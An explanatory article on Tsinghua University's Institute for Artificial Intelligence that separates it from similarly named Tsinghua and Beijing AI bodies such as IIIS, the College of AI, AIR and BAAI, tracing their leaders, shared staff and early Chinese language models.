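# The Tsinghua Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its ties to other Tsinghua and Beijing AI institutions

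## What is the Tsinghua Institute for AI, and which institutions is it confused with?

The Tsinghua Institute for Artificial Intelligence (人工智能研究院, or Institute for AI for short) is a research institute of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua founded it on 28 June 2018 to work on the basic theory of AI. Its first dean was Zhang Bo, a computer scientist who wanted AI systems to be safe, reliable and explainable. Several other AI bodies at or near Tsinghua have similar names and some of the same people, so it is easy to credit one with another's staff, research or companies.

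### The founding

Tsinghua announced the institute at a two-day AI symposium it held with Google in Beijing. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* lists Zhang Bo as dean and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner (the highest honour in computer science), as head of the academic committee. Yao already ran another Tsinghua institute. The university's president, Qiu Yong, argued that AI still lacked a basic theoretical framework and that universities were especially well placed to look for one.

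Zhang was in his eighties by then. According to Tsinghua University's official biography, *张钹院士简介*, he was born in 1935, began teaching at Tsinghua in 1958 after graduating there that year, and did AI research at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982. His best-known theoretical work concerns how to solve a problem by moving between coarser and finer descriptions of it. He is an academician (elected member) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. VentureBeat's *Tsinghua University plans to open AI research center in China* mistakenly calls him "dean of the Chinese Academy of Sciences".

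The institute's stated aims put basic theory first, but it planned to work with industry from the start. Synced named Google, Tencent, the search company Sogou and "Horizontal Robotics" (presumably a slip for Horizon Robotics, a Beijing chip maker) as companies that would work with the institute on core algorithms and new kinds of AI hardware. China Daily's *AI education booms as China cultivates talent* (2018) gives the same order of priorities: theory, then cross-disciplinary work and links to industry. These were intentions at launch, and they don't show that any of the companies later did joint research with the institute or paid for it.

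Tsinghua was also catching up with other universities. In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and by December of that year, 71 Chinese colleges offered courses in the field. Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, noted that Tsinghua was not the first to set up a specialist AI unit, although the ranking site CSRankings placed it second in the world for AI research.

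Jeff Dean, then the head of AI at Google, joined the Tsinghua University Advisory Committee on Computer Science, not the institute. The university announced his appointment at the symposium where it launched the institute, which is probably why reports of the launch can give the impression that he joined it. Synced's headline mentions the appointment and the launch together, but its article distinguishes them. Two weeks later, Boynton wrote that Yao and Dean would support the new institute "through committee roles", which is true only of Yao.

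VentureBeat and Axios both reported that Dean was on the computer science committee. The Axios article, *The devil's bargain for AI companies working in China* (2018), is about whether American researchers' work in China might help the Chinese state. The committee was active in its own right, and a Tsinghua University news list records its second meeting in September 2018.

### How the institute works

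The institute does its research through centres. Most of the professors who run them belong to Tsinghua's departments, especially the Department of Computer Science and Technology.

Several centres opened in 2019, including the Knowledge Intelligence Research Center in January. The Center for Fundamental Theories opened on 13 May, with the machine-learning researcher Zhu Jun as director. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) describes a plan for interdisciplinary studies, international recruitment, a relaxed academic environment and a yearly AI meeting open to all. Zhu said that progress on fundamental theory is hard to predict, and he made no promises about results.

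The Big Data Intelligence Research Center followed in September. Its subject was the theory and computing methods of learning from large amounts of data, and it was meant to draw on cognitive science and social science as well as data science. Zhang Bo also wanted it to build links with industry and researchers abroad. Xinhua's *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019) says that the institute "coordinated" the centre, which doesn't establish how much of the centre's staff and budget the institute controlled.

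Shi Yuanchun's career shows how the staffing works. She has taught in the computer science department since 1993. Her profile from Tsinghua University also makes her director of the institute's centre for human-computer interaction, director of a Ministry of Education laboratory and president of Qinghai University, more than a thousand kilometres away. The institute's later Foundation Model Research Center likewise took its director and both deputy directors from the computer science department. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.)

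Staff numbers also suggest that departments employ the people who run the Institute for AI's centres. Tsinghua University (2025) reports that its School of Information Science and Technology, the umbrella over computer science, electronics, automation and related fields, had 500 teachers at the end of 2024. It divides all 500 among seven units, including 105 in computer science and 122 in electronic engineering, and the Institute is not one of the seven. This doesn't prove that the Institute has no professors of its own, since it may have some staff outside the school.

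Attribution is hard largely because of this arrangement. One professor can teach in a department, direct a centre at the institute and advise a company, and journalists writing about that professor's work often credit it only to "Tsinghua".

### Third-generation AI

Zhang Bo presented his programme for what he calls third-generation AI at the opening of the theory centre. In his account, first-generation systems ran on knowledge that researchers had written as logical rules; they could solve well-defined problems but could not learn. Second-generation systems learn from data, and some beat humans at tasks such as image recognition. Zhang thinks they have two weaknesses. People can't explain why such a system reaches a given answer, and so can't predict when it will fail. The systems are also fragile. Xinhua gives the example of a photograph of a sloth, which an AI system may take for a racing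 car after changes too small for a person to notice. The third generation would combine knowledge and data to make systems that can learn but that people can also understand and rely on. Zhang wants this because AI was beginning to be used in self-driving cars, surgery and power grids, where an unexplained mistake is much less tolerable than in a voice assistant. Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014, four years before the institute existed. In 2019 Zhang set out a diagnosis and a direction for research, but the hard part, finding a working method for combining rules with learning, remained to be done.

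### Who has led it, and who leads it now

Zhang Bo led the institute through its first years. English sources call him both "dean" and "director", which are translations of the same Chinese title, 院长. He later became honorary dean, and Zhang Yaoxue took over as head, with Sun Maosong, a language-processing specialist, as executive vice dean. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center* lists all three in these posts, and a speaker biography at the World Robot Conference also calls Zhang Bo honorary dean.

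Zhang Yaoxue came from a different part of the field, computer networks and operating systems, according to Tsinghua University's *张尧学院士简介*. The profile says he was also head of higher education at the Ministry of Education and president of Central South University. It lists him as a computer science professor on a joint appointment, a post held at two institutions at once. The change of dean therefore kept the institute close to the computer science department, which counts both men among its academicians.

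It is less clear who leads the institute in 2026. Zhang Yaoxue is the last confirmed head, but the announcement naming him dates from Wang Xiqin's time as university president. Li Luming now holds that office. *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (The Wire China, 2026) includes a photograph of him welcoming the chemist Omar Yaghi to the university in July 2026. Zhang was born in 1956, so it would not be surprising if he had a successor by now.

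The institute probably still exists, though there is little evidence of recent activity. In 2026, Shi Yuanchun's online profile still listed her post at the institute's centre, but university web pages often stay up after the posts they describe have ended. There is much more evidence of activity at other Tsinghua bodies. Tsinghua University's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) contains about thirty pages of AI research from the first half of the year by Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Even if the Institute for AI published nothing, its professors could still be working, since they can publish under their departments' names.

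### The institutions with similar names

Six other organizations matter for understanding the institute's connections. Four are part of Tsinghua, one is a company, and one is a non-profit outside the university.

| Body | Chinese name | Founded | Founder or first head | Legal kind | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institute for AI | 人工智能研究院 | 2018 | Zhang Bo | University unit | Basic theory of AI, research across departments |
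| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) | 交叉信息研究院 | 2011 | Andrew Yao | University unit | Teaching and research in AI, computer science and quantum information |
| College of AI | 人工智能学院 | 2024 | Andrew Yao | University unit | Core theory and architecture of AI, AI applied to other fields, training of researchers |
| Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) | 智能产业研究院 | 2020 | Zhang Ya-Qin | University unit | Research with and for companies |
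| Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) | 知识工程研究室 | Mid-1990s | First head uncertain | Laboratory in the computer science department | Knowledge graphs, data mining, language models |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 智谱 | 2019 | Tang Jie | Company, listed in Hong Kong | Building and selling foundation models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 北京智源人工智能研究院 | 2018 | Zhang Hongjiang, first chairman | City-backed non-profit | AI research outside any one university |

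Sina's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) calls Tang Jie the founder of Zhipu AI, but it is a reposted article and not a strong source. Tang is a Tsinghua professor, and the company grew out of KEG, where he worked with others.

Much of the confusion comes from the Chinese names. BAAI's full name ends with the seven characters that make up the Institute for AI's whole name, so a writer who drops "Beijing Zhiyuan" from the front names the wrong body. The College of AI's name differs from the institute's only in its ending, 学院 (college) instead of 研究院 (research institute). The college is newer and, unlike the institute, recruits students. When it opened, People's Daily Online reported Yao's appointment as its first dean, and a reader who remembers Yao's committee post at the Institute for AI could easily take the college for the same place under a new name. AIR is confused with the institute mostly in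 English, because "Institute for AI Industry Research" begins with "Institute for AI".

The computer science department has its own AI institute, 人工智能研究所, which is easily confused with the university-level one because their Chinese names differ only in the last character and English uses "institute" for both. Liu Yang once headed the department's institute, according to a newsletter from Tsinghua University, and a brochure from Tsinghua University (2022) lists him as deputy dean of AIR. Someone who reads in English that he "led Tsinghua's AI institute" would naturally but wrongly assume that he was one of Zhang Bo's successors at the university-level institute.

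The Institute for AI International Governance, or I-AIIG, studies policy and doesn't build AI systems. It is active, and Tsinghua University lists an event that it co-hosted on 6 July 2026 at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both I-AIIG and the Institute for AI work on safe AI, I-AIIG through rules and diplomacy and the Institute for AI through system design, so foreign readers interested in AI safety may well come across I-AIIG first.

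### Four kinds of tie

Nearly all of these bodies have links with one another, so it helps to separate four kinds of tie, some more informative than others.

- A governance tie exists when someone from one body has a seat where another body takes decisions or gets advice, such as a board or an academic committee. I-AIIG's committee is a good example: Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee* lists Andrew Yao, Zhang Bo and Zhang Ya-Qin together, along with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Seats like these are easy to find in public records, but a committee may meet once a year and change nothing.
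- A personnel tie exists when one person works in two bodies, either at once, as Shi Yuanchun does, or one after the other, as Liu Yang did.
- Joint research means that two bodies produce something together: a paper, a model, a dataset or a shared centre. A finished paper is better evidence than the opening of a centre, which may or may not lead to any work.
- Money covers shareholdings, grants, contracts and donations. It matters most with a spin-off, a company that people found to commercialise a university group's research, because the university or its professors may own part of it.

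It also matters which part of Tsinghua each tie involves. The Wire China calls Tsinghua "the institution behind Zhipu AI", which is fair for the university as a whole but doesn't establish a link to the Institute for AI. Google had both kinds of tie in June 2018. Its planned work on algorithms with Zhang Bo's institute would have been joint research with the Institute for AI itself, if it went ahead. Jeff Dean's committee seat was a governance tie to Tsinghua's computer scientists and would have existed even without the institute.

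## How does it differ from Andrew Yao's institutes and from Zhang Ya-Qin's AIR?

The Institute for AI differs from Yao's institutes and AIR mainly in who employs its researchers, and much less in what they study. It relies mostly on professors from Tsinghua's departments, while IIIS and the College of AI, both under Andrew Yao, hire their own professors and train their own students. AIR also has its own research staff, and companies pay for part of its work.

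### IIIS and the Yao Class

Yao came to Tsinghua from Princeton in 2004 and launched an undergraduate computer science programme, the Yao Class, in 2005, according to Tsinghua IIIS. His institute, IIIS, followed in January 2011, seven years before the Institute for AI. It describes itself as the first institution in mainland China devoted to interdisciplinary information sciences. Its early strength was theoretical computer science. It added quantum information in 2011, and AI is now its third main field.

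IIIS and the Institute for AI both work on basic theory, but Yao and Zhang Bo mean different things by it. Yao studies what algorithms can do and how much computation they need. His best-known result, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, is the min-max principle, which concerns algorithms that make random choices. For any probability distribution over inputs, some algorithm that makes no random choices needs the least computation on average. Yao proved that every randomised algorithm needs at least that much computation, on average, on its own worst input. A researcher can therefore show that a problem is hard for every randomised algorithm by finding one distribution of inputs that is hard for every algorithm that makes no random choices. Zhang Bo's third-generation AI is a proposal for how to build AI systems,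 and nobody could prove or refute it mathematically in this way.

IIIS does applied work as well as theory. Its faculty list includes cryptographers and quantum physicists, along with people who work on robots, chips and self-driving cars. It also includes some of Yao's former students. Yi Wu graduated from the Yao Class in 2014, took his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and worked at OpenAI. Kaifeng Lyu, a 2019 graduate, was due to start as an assistant professor in autumn 2025. He works on machine learning theory and AI safety, so IIIS now has at least one researcher on a question that Zhang Bo made central to the Institute for AI.

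Students in the Yao Class choose between computer science, AI and quantum information. Tsinghua IIIS presents these as tracks within one programme, while the South China Morning Post describes AI and quantum information as separate, more specialised classes that Yao set up later. Yao oversees the curriculum and still teaches.

By January 2024, IIIS had trained more than 600 undergraduates, 167 PhDs and 85 master's graduates. In another set of figures, the institute lists "360+" undergraduates and "660+" graduate students, but the labels appear to be swapped. When it compiled that second set, IIIS had more than 610 full-time students on campus and had recruited 32 senior researchers from overseas.

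The Institute for AI has no comparable faculty or student body of its own. Zhu Jun was already a computer science professor when he became director of its theory centre in 2019, and he still is one. If Tsinghua closed the institute, most of its professors could continue working in their departments, whereas closing IIIS would mean finding new places for a whole faculty and several hundred students.

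IIIS also has its own "AI Center", which is separate from the Institute for AI's centres despite the similar name. Its work ranges from reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) to computational economics.

### The College of AI

Tsinghua founded the College of AI on 27 April 2024. The university's announcement lists two directions for the college: the "core foundational theories and architectures of AI", and "AI + X", the use of AI in other disciplines. The college's own introduction puts new theories, efficient algorithms, robotics and future kinds of computing under the first, and medicine, vehicles, energy and the governance of AI under the second.

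The first direction is very close to the reason Tsinghua gave for founding the Institute for AI six years earlier. The second also has a precedent, since the older institute planned to work across disciplines. The college also intends to study AI safety theory, and one of its headlines is about a paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, on moving large-model safety beyond "shallow alignment". The college's list of directions does not include Zhang Bo's idea of joining knowledge-driven and data-driven methods.

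At first, the college recruited its staff much as the Institute for AI does. Yao (2025), in *Message From Dean*, told students that it had "started from scratch" by appointing professors from across Tsinghua as adjuncts. But he also planned to recruit 50 full-time professors within five years, and had hired ten, all young, in the first year. In a recruitment notice, Tsinghua College of AI offers new faculty start-up funds, computing power and two university-funded doctoral places a year.

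The college can also admit those doctoral students. Tsinghua University's *094 College of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four doctoral programmes for international applicants in 2026. All are in established disciplines such as computer science and control engineering, and none has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Students at the college rotate among research groups before choosing a direction.

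Many of the college's early part-time faculty came from IIIS, Yao's other institute. Tsinghua College of AI's *The 2024 Outstanding Undergraduate Summer Camp of the College of AI* (2024) lists ten part-time faculty members whose groups presented their work in May 2024. Five of them (Deng Dongling, Gao Yang, Ma Kaisheng, Xu Huazhe and Yi Li) are also on the IIIS faculty list. In its staffing, the college looks more like an offshoot of IIIS than a successor to the Institute for AI.

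Tsinghua's public record doesn't show whether the college absorbed or replaced the older Institute for AI. The founding announcement, the college's introduction, Yao's speech and the admissions page don't mention the institute. Yao's remark about starting from scratch is evidence against a merger or a change of name. Zhang Bo, who founded the institute, sits on the college's academic committee, but the summer-camp article lists the committee's members as coming from IIIS, the computer science and automation departments, and AIR, and doesn't mention his institute.

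Tsinghua most likely kept the Institute for AI and put its new professorships into the college. This is an inference, and a notice from the university could prove it wrong. A merger would probably have left some trace, such as the transfer of a research centre, but Chinese universities sometimes let an institute become inactive without announcing that it has closed.

China Daily (2025) reported that Tsinghua announced a third, separate "AI college" in March 2025, an undergraduate school that planned to admit about 150 students that year. This is probably the Wuqiong College mentioned in Tsinghua University's (2026) biography of Zhu Jun. Zhu, who directs one of the Institute for AI's centres, is the college's associate dean.

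### AIR and its companies

Zhang Ya-Qin came to Tsinghua from business, after 16 years at Microsoft and five as president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Baidu Ex-President Zhang Yaqin to Take Up Tsinghua University Chair* (Xu, 2020) reported that he would teach at the School of Vehicle and Mobility, which suited his interest in self-driving cars. AIR opened on 1 December 2020.

AIR differs most clearly from Zhang Bo's Institute for AI in its purpose. The Institute for AI also wanted industrial partners, but AIR exists to work with them. *About AIR* describes the university and companies as "double engines for innovation" and sets out to improve whole industries with AI. A 2021 AIR newsletter calls it an applied research institution and names transport, connected devices and healthcare as its fields.

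The early hires fit that purpose. Ma Wei-Ying, who founded AIR with Zhang, had been a vice president of ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and head of its AI laboratory. Nie Zaiqing came from Alibaba, where he was chief scientist for its smart speaker. Liu Yunxin and Liu Jingjing came from Microsoft, where Ma and Nie had also worked. Tsinghua University said in a 2022 brochure that 78% of AIR's researchers had experience of industrial research. A separate team, which includes former staff of Google, Baidu and Huawei, manages AIR's work with companies.

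Much of that work goes through joint centres. AIR and a company set up each centre for a fixed period, and a management committee reviews its results and decides what to study next. In September 2025, for example, the chief executive of the telecoms software company AsiaInfo attended the committee meeting for its centre with AIR, according to Tsinghua AIR. The committee set new research goals in areas such as spatial intelligence. The company therefore has a formal and fairly direct influence on the research agenda.

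The joint research centre with ByteDance has produced the best-known result. In March 2025 it released DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method for training language models to reason, along with the code and data. The researchers used it to train an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Tsinghua AIR reports that the model scored 50 on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, and beat a comparable DeepSeek model with half as many training steps. The centre's director, Zhou Hao, used to lead research teams at ByteDance.

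Some companies also give money. GDS, which runs data centres, has paid for named professorships at AIR since 2021 and in November 2025 agreed to support them for another five years. AIR also built a system for GDS that cut the energy used by its data centres' air-cooling equipment by 14–21%. Because GDS is both a donor and a partner, its philanthropy is hard to separate from contract research.

AIR's researchers have started or joined companies too. AIR lists Ma as a co-founder of Helixon and Nie as chief scientist of PharMolix. AIR and PharMolix released BioMedGPT, an open foundation model for biomedicine, in 2023 and an upgraded version in March 2025. Ma's and Nie's roles don't establish that Tsinghua owns shares in either company, and AIR's accounts of the companies describe no involvement by the Institute for AI.

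### From Zhang Ya-Qin to Yang Liu

AIR changed deans in the second half of 2025. Its newsletter for the first half of the year still lists Zhang as dean, including at a ceremony on 13 June. The next newsletter lists him as founding dean and, in an item for September, Yang Liu as dean. AIR may have written that item in December, when Liu was already dean, so the newsletter doesn't establish the month of the change. Tsinghua AIR's *About Dean* gives only the year, 2025. Zhang is still a chair professor and continued to represent AIR at conferences and meetings with companies after the change.

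Liu's background is more academic than Zhang's. He studied at Wuhan University, earned a doctorate in computing at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2007 and stayed there as a researcher until 2011. He then joined Tsinghua's computer science department, where he became a full professor in 2019 and headed the department's own AI institute. He specializes in language processing, especially machine translation.

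Yang Liu joined AIR at its start in 2020 and kept his professorship. His current biography lists him as executive dean from 2020 to 2025, but AIR's 2021 newsletter lists him as a deputy dean, so he probably received the more senior title later. He was also a deputy director of the computer science department for a time, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yang Liu*. His best-known project at AIR is Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital in which language models play both doctors and patients so that the doctor models can improve with practice.

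A second Yang Liu worked at AIR from 2021 to 2025. She came from WeBank, an online bank, and specialised in federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with its separate owners. A search for the dean's papers by name may also return hers.

### The people they share

Yao holds a post in each of these bodies but runs only two. Tsinghua University still listed him as dean of both in July 2026.

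| Body | Yao's post | Date of the evidence | What the post involves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIIS | Dean | July 2026 | Running the institute, overseeing the Yao Class |
| College of AI | Dean, member of the academic committee | July 2026 (dean), 2024 (committee) | Leading the college and its recruitment |
| Institute for AI | Head of the academic committee | June 2018 | Academic advice |
| AIR | Member of the academic advisory committee | Undated | Academic advice |

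Tsinghua AIR identifies one committee member by his titles, as dean of IIIS and a Turing Award winner, and only Yao fits that description. Other members include Turing Award winners from Berkeley and Cornell, which suggests a panel of eminent outsiders rather than a working research group. AIR's committees also include Tsinghua officials, among them the dean of computer science and the director of the finance office. No one is listed as a representative of the Institute for AI.

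Yao's seat at the Institute for AI gave him a say in its academic direction, at least in 2018, but it isn't evidence that he did research with Zhang Bo's centres or that IIIS had any part in them. Yao, Zhang Bo and Zhang Ya-Qin also sit together on the College of AI's academic committee. That is the clearest link between the three founders, but it only shows that they share a governance role.

Liu's career is better evidence of a working connection, but it connects AIR with the computer science department rather than with Zhang Bo's institute. Two papers on his AIR profile, from 2016 and 2017, have Sun Maosong as a co-author, and Sun later became executive vice dean of the Institute for AI. Both papers, which are about machine translation, came out before either institute existed, so they are evidence of an old partnership within one department rather than a link between the institutes.

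AIR and the College of AI share doctoral students, with no visible involvement from the Institute for AI. Lan Yanyan, a deputy dean of AIR, supervises doctoral students at the "School of Artificial Intelligence", presumably another translation of the college's name. Chen Boyuan, an undergraduate who won Tsinghua's top student scholarship in 2025, had been an intern at AIR since his second year. He was due to start a doctorate in 2026 at both AIR and the college, with Zhang Ya-Qin as his supervisor. Supervisors and students work together regularly for years and usually write some papers together, so this tie is much stronger than a committee seat. It probably suits both sides, because AIR gets students and the young college gets experienced supervisors.

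AIR's 2025 newsletters report no paper or project with the Institute for AI, but they report several with the computer science department. One, from April 2025, also involved the company DeepSeek and concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers made the scores more accurate by using more computation for each judgment, and their model outperformed some that were many times larger. Another, which also involved Alibaba's cloud business and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained several AI agents to work together on tasks in software and on the web, partly by working out how much each agent contributed to the result.

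This is only weak evidence that AIR and the Institute for AI do no research together, since the newsletters cover selected highlights and may credit a professor's work only to a department. A proper count would require checking each author's affiliations on the papers. Even then, a paper might list both institutes only because one person holds posts at both.

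## What has it shared with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence?

BAAI and Tsinghua have shared researchers, computing power and several early Chinese language models. Little of this involved the Institute for AI as an institution. The Institute's strongest tie to BAAI was Zhang Bo, who chaired BAAI's academic advisory committee in 2019. Most of the joint research came from Tsinghua's computer science department, and AIR later ran its own drug-discovery project with BAAI.

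### What BAAI is

The governments of Beijing and its Haidian district set up BAAI on 14 November 2018, less than five months after Tsinghua founded the Institute for AI. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) reports that China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the ceremony. The city had already set up similar institutions for brain research and quantum information. BAAI's first dean, Huang Tiejun, came from Peking University, where he headed the computer science department.

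Tsinghua was one of several supporters of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) also lists the Ministry of Science and Technology, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii. BAAI says in a notice on Tsinghua's careers site that its founding members include companies, universities and research institutes. Neither account mentions the Institute for AI, so the founding tie is to the university as a whole.

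Like the Institute for AI, BAAI put basic theory first. It also had to carry out the city's own AI plan, a task no university unit had. For that it needed researchers from several universities and companies, and at first it had few of its own.

### The BAAI Scholars programme

BAAI paid people who already had jobs elsewhere. In April 2019 it announced that it would support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). By the end of October it had chosen 69. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) quotes Huang as saying that BAAI supported these people while protecting the rights of existing institutions. It lists four grades, which were chief scientist, research project manager, researcher and young scientist.

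In practice the title worked much like a fellowship. China University of Petroleum (2021) listed it among Beijing's talent schemes and told departments not to nominate people who already had support from such schemes.

This probably explains most of the double affiliations. A Tsinghua professor who became a BAAI Scholar could stay in the same laboratory with the same students but now had a second institution to credit, so a group could publish under both names even if no full-time BAAI employee had worked on the paper. BAAI's count of papers was also generous. In November 2021 Beijing Daily reported that BAAI had "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in three years.

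Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, doubted in 2019 that BAAI was adding much to technical research. His example was Objects365, a large set of labelled images that BAAI presented as its own release. The paper behind it came from Megvii researchers, who acknowledged BAAI as one of three sources of support. Ding guessed that BAAI had contributed some extra money or coordination, and asked why a company would not work with Tsinghua directly. BAAI supplied the computers for the language models that followed, which partly answers his question.

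### Who held posts at both

| Person | Place at Tsinghua | Role at BAAI | Date of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang Bo | First dean of the Institute for AI | Chair of the academic advisory committee | October 2019 |
| Tang Jie | Computer science department (KEG) | Academic vice-dean, head of the open-data centre | October 2019 |
| Sun Maosong | Executive vice dean of the Institute for AI, computer science professor | Title unconfirmed | Papers from 2020 and 2021 |
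| Zhu Jun | Director of an Institute for AI centre, computer science professor | Unconfirmed | None |
| Ma Wei-Ying | Chief scientist of AIR | Former director of the health computing centre | 2024 |
| Lan Yanyan | Deputy dean of AIR | Former young scientist | June 2021 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Distinguished visiting professor at AIR | Chairman, later chair of the academic advisory committee | 2019 and 2021 (chairman), 2024 (committee) |

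Zhang Bo's post is the closest thing to a formal link between BAAI and the Institute for AI. His committee had seven members, including the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft and Michael Jordan of Berkeley, and was due to meet for the first time during BAAI's October 2019 conference. The committee gave advice, so this was a fairly light governance tie. By 2024 Zhang Hongjiang was the chair, so the tie had ended or at least changed.

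Tang Jie was much more involved in running BAAI. As academic vice-dean he was one of its managers, and his open-data centre was meant to set standards and build a platform for sharing data. But Tang worked in KEG, which belongs to the computer science department, so his posts don't connect BAAI with Zhang Bo's institute.

Sun Maosong's link to BAAI is less clear. Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun* dates his post as executive vice dean of the Institute for AI from 2018, and he has been a professor in the computer science department since 2002. He co-wrote two papers that name BAAI, but each has a single affiliation line for all its authors, which doesn't establish that Sun himself held a post there. If he did, he would be a second senior link between the two institutes, after Zhang Bo.

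The AIR connections are easier to document, but some are in the past. Tsinghua AIR lists Lan Yanyan as a former BAAI young scientist and a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). She probably won the BAAI title while at CAS, in which case it was never a tie to Tsinghua. In June 2021, Zhang Hongjiang was both BAAI's chairman and a visiting professor at AIR. AIR's staff page now describes the chairmanship in the past tense.

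AIR and BAAI were also setting up a joint centre for health computing in 2021, and in the first half of 2024 the centre completed tests of two AI systems for finding drugs. One of them, DrugCLIP, treats drug discovery as a retrieval problem, much as a search engine matches a query to documents. According to Tsinghua AIR, it can screen tens of millions of molecules in seconds, more than 1,000 times as fast as the commercial program Glide. Laboratory experiments then confirmed promising compounds for 5HT2A, a target for antidepressants. This joint work is stronger evidence of a working tie with BAAI than any of the committee seats, but the tie is with AIR rather than the Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

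### The language models of 2020 and 2021

Tsinghua and BAAI collaborated most closely on language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but about 93% of its training text was English and outsiders couldn't download it. *CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) described a Chinese model of the same general type, which learns by predicting the next piece of text. It had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and learned from 100 gigabytes of Chinese text. BAAI provided the computing for training, which took two weeks on 64 graphics processors.

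CPM did well on some tasks without any training for them. When choosing which of ten idioms fitted a gap in a passage, it was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It was much worse at answering questions about a text. On one test, its answers exactly matched the correct ones only 1.3% of the time, partly because it tended to write long, repetitive replies.

According to the paper, Liu Zhiyuan, Huang Minlie and Han Wentao designed and led the research, while Sun Maosong and Tang Jie gave advice. Sun, the Institute for AI's executive vice dean, therefore had a minor role.

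In *CPM-2*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) followed with a Chinese-English model of 11 billion parameters. To save computing, they trained it first on Chinese alone and then on both languages. They then copied parts of the model several times to make a version with 198 billion parameters, in which each piece of text passes through only one of the copies at each layer. The 11-billion version scored slightly higher overall than mT5-XXL, a Google model of similar size, on a set of mostly Chinese tasks, and clearly higher on school mathematics problems. BAAI again provided the computing. It also helped collect the training text, which came from WuDaoCorpus, the dataset of BAAI's WuDao project.

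BAAI presented its large models to the public under the name WuDao. WuDao 1.0 came out in 2021, and WuDao 2.0 followed that June. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and handled both images and text. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), BAAI reported that the model matched or beat the best results on nine benchmarks, and BAAI signed up 22 partner companies, including Xiaomi and the video company Kuaishou. The parameter count is a weaker guide to the model's ability than the publicity suggested, because a large model may not use all its parameters at once. CPM-2's larger version, for example, had 18 times as many parameters as the smaller one but used only a fraction of them on any given word.

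*GLM* (2021) mattered more in the long run, because Zhipu AI's later models take their name from it. Du, Qian and colleagues wanted one model that could both understand and write text. GPT and similar models suit writing because they read only from left to right. Models like Google's BERT use the words on both sides of a gap, which suits understanding, but they are bad at filling gaps of several words.

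GLM combines the two. During training, the researchers remove random stretches of text, three tokens long on average (a token is a word or part of one), until at least 15% of the text is missing. The model processes all the remaining text in both directions and fills the gaps in random order, writing each one from left to right. Each token carries two position numbers, one for where the gap is in the text and one for where the token is within the gap. Each gap takes up only one position in the text, so the model has no advance information about how long the answer should be, as in real use.

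With the same training data and a similar size, GLM scored 4.6 to 5 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, a set of eight hard language-understanding tasks. These were small English models with at most 515 million parameters, so the paper contributed a training method rather than a powerful system.

The affiliations on the papers of this period are fairly consistent:

| Paper | First released | Tsinghua affiliation | Other affiliations |
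| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CPM* | December 2020 | Computer science department | BAAI |
| Du and colleagues, *GLM* | March 2021 | Tsinghua University | BAAI, MIT, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| *CogView* | May 2021 | Tsinghua University | BAAI, Alibaba |
| Zhang and colleagues, *CPM-2* | June 2021 | Computer science department | BAAI |
| *Pre-Trained Models* | June 2021 | Computer science department, AIR | Renmin University, Fudan University, OneFlow |

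None of the five papers lists the Institute for AI. The CPM researchers released their code through an online account called "TsinghuaAI", which readers could easily mistake for the institute's, but the papers credit the department.

The last two rows suggest that researchers' listed affiliations varied from paper to paper. *Pre-Trained Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field in the same month that CPM-2 appeared, and several people worked on both papers, but only CPM-2 carries BAAI's name. The survey lists Tang Jie, a co-author, only under the computer science department, although a month earlier *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on generating images from text, had listed him under both Tsinghua and BAAI. Researchers apparently named BAAI when it had supported the particular project, and training a large model takes far more computing than writing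 a survey.

The Institute for AI doesn't appear in these papers, but it may still have contributed to the work, since its professors can publish under their departments' names. Crediting it with CPM, WuDao or GLM would require other evidence, such as a grant or a centre that hosted the work.

### BAAI's move to its own staff

BAAI was already becoming less dependent on university professors in 2021. That November it had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers and 94 part-time scholars. Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* that several of the people who built WuDao had since left to run start-ups. Wang Zhongyuan by then headed BAAI.

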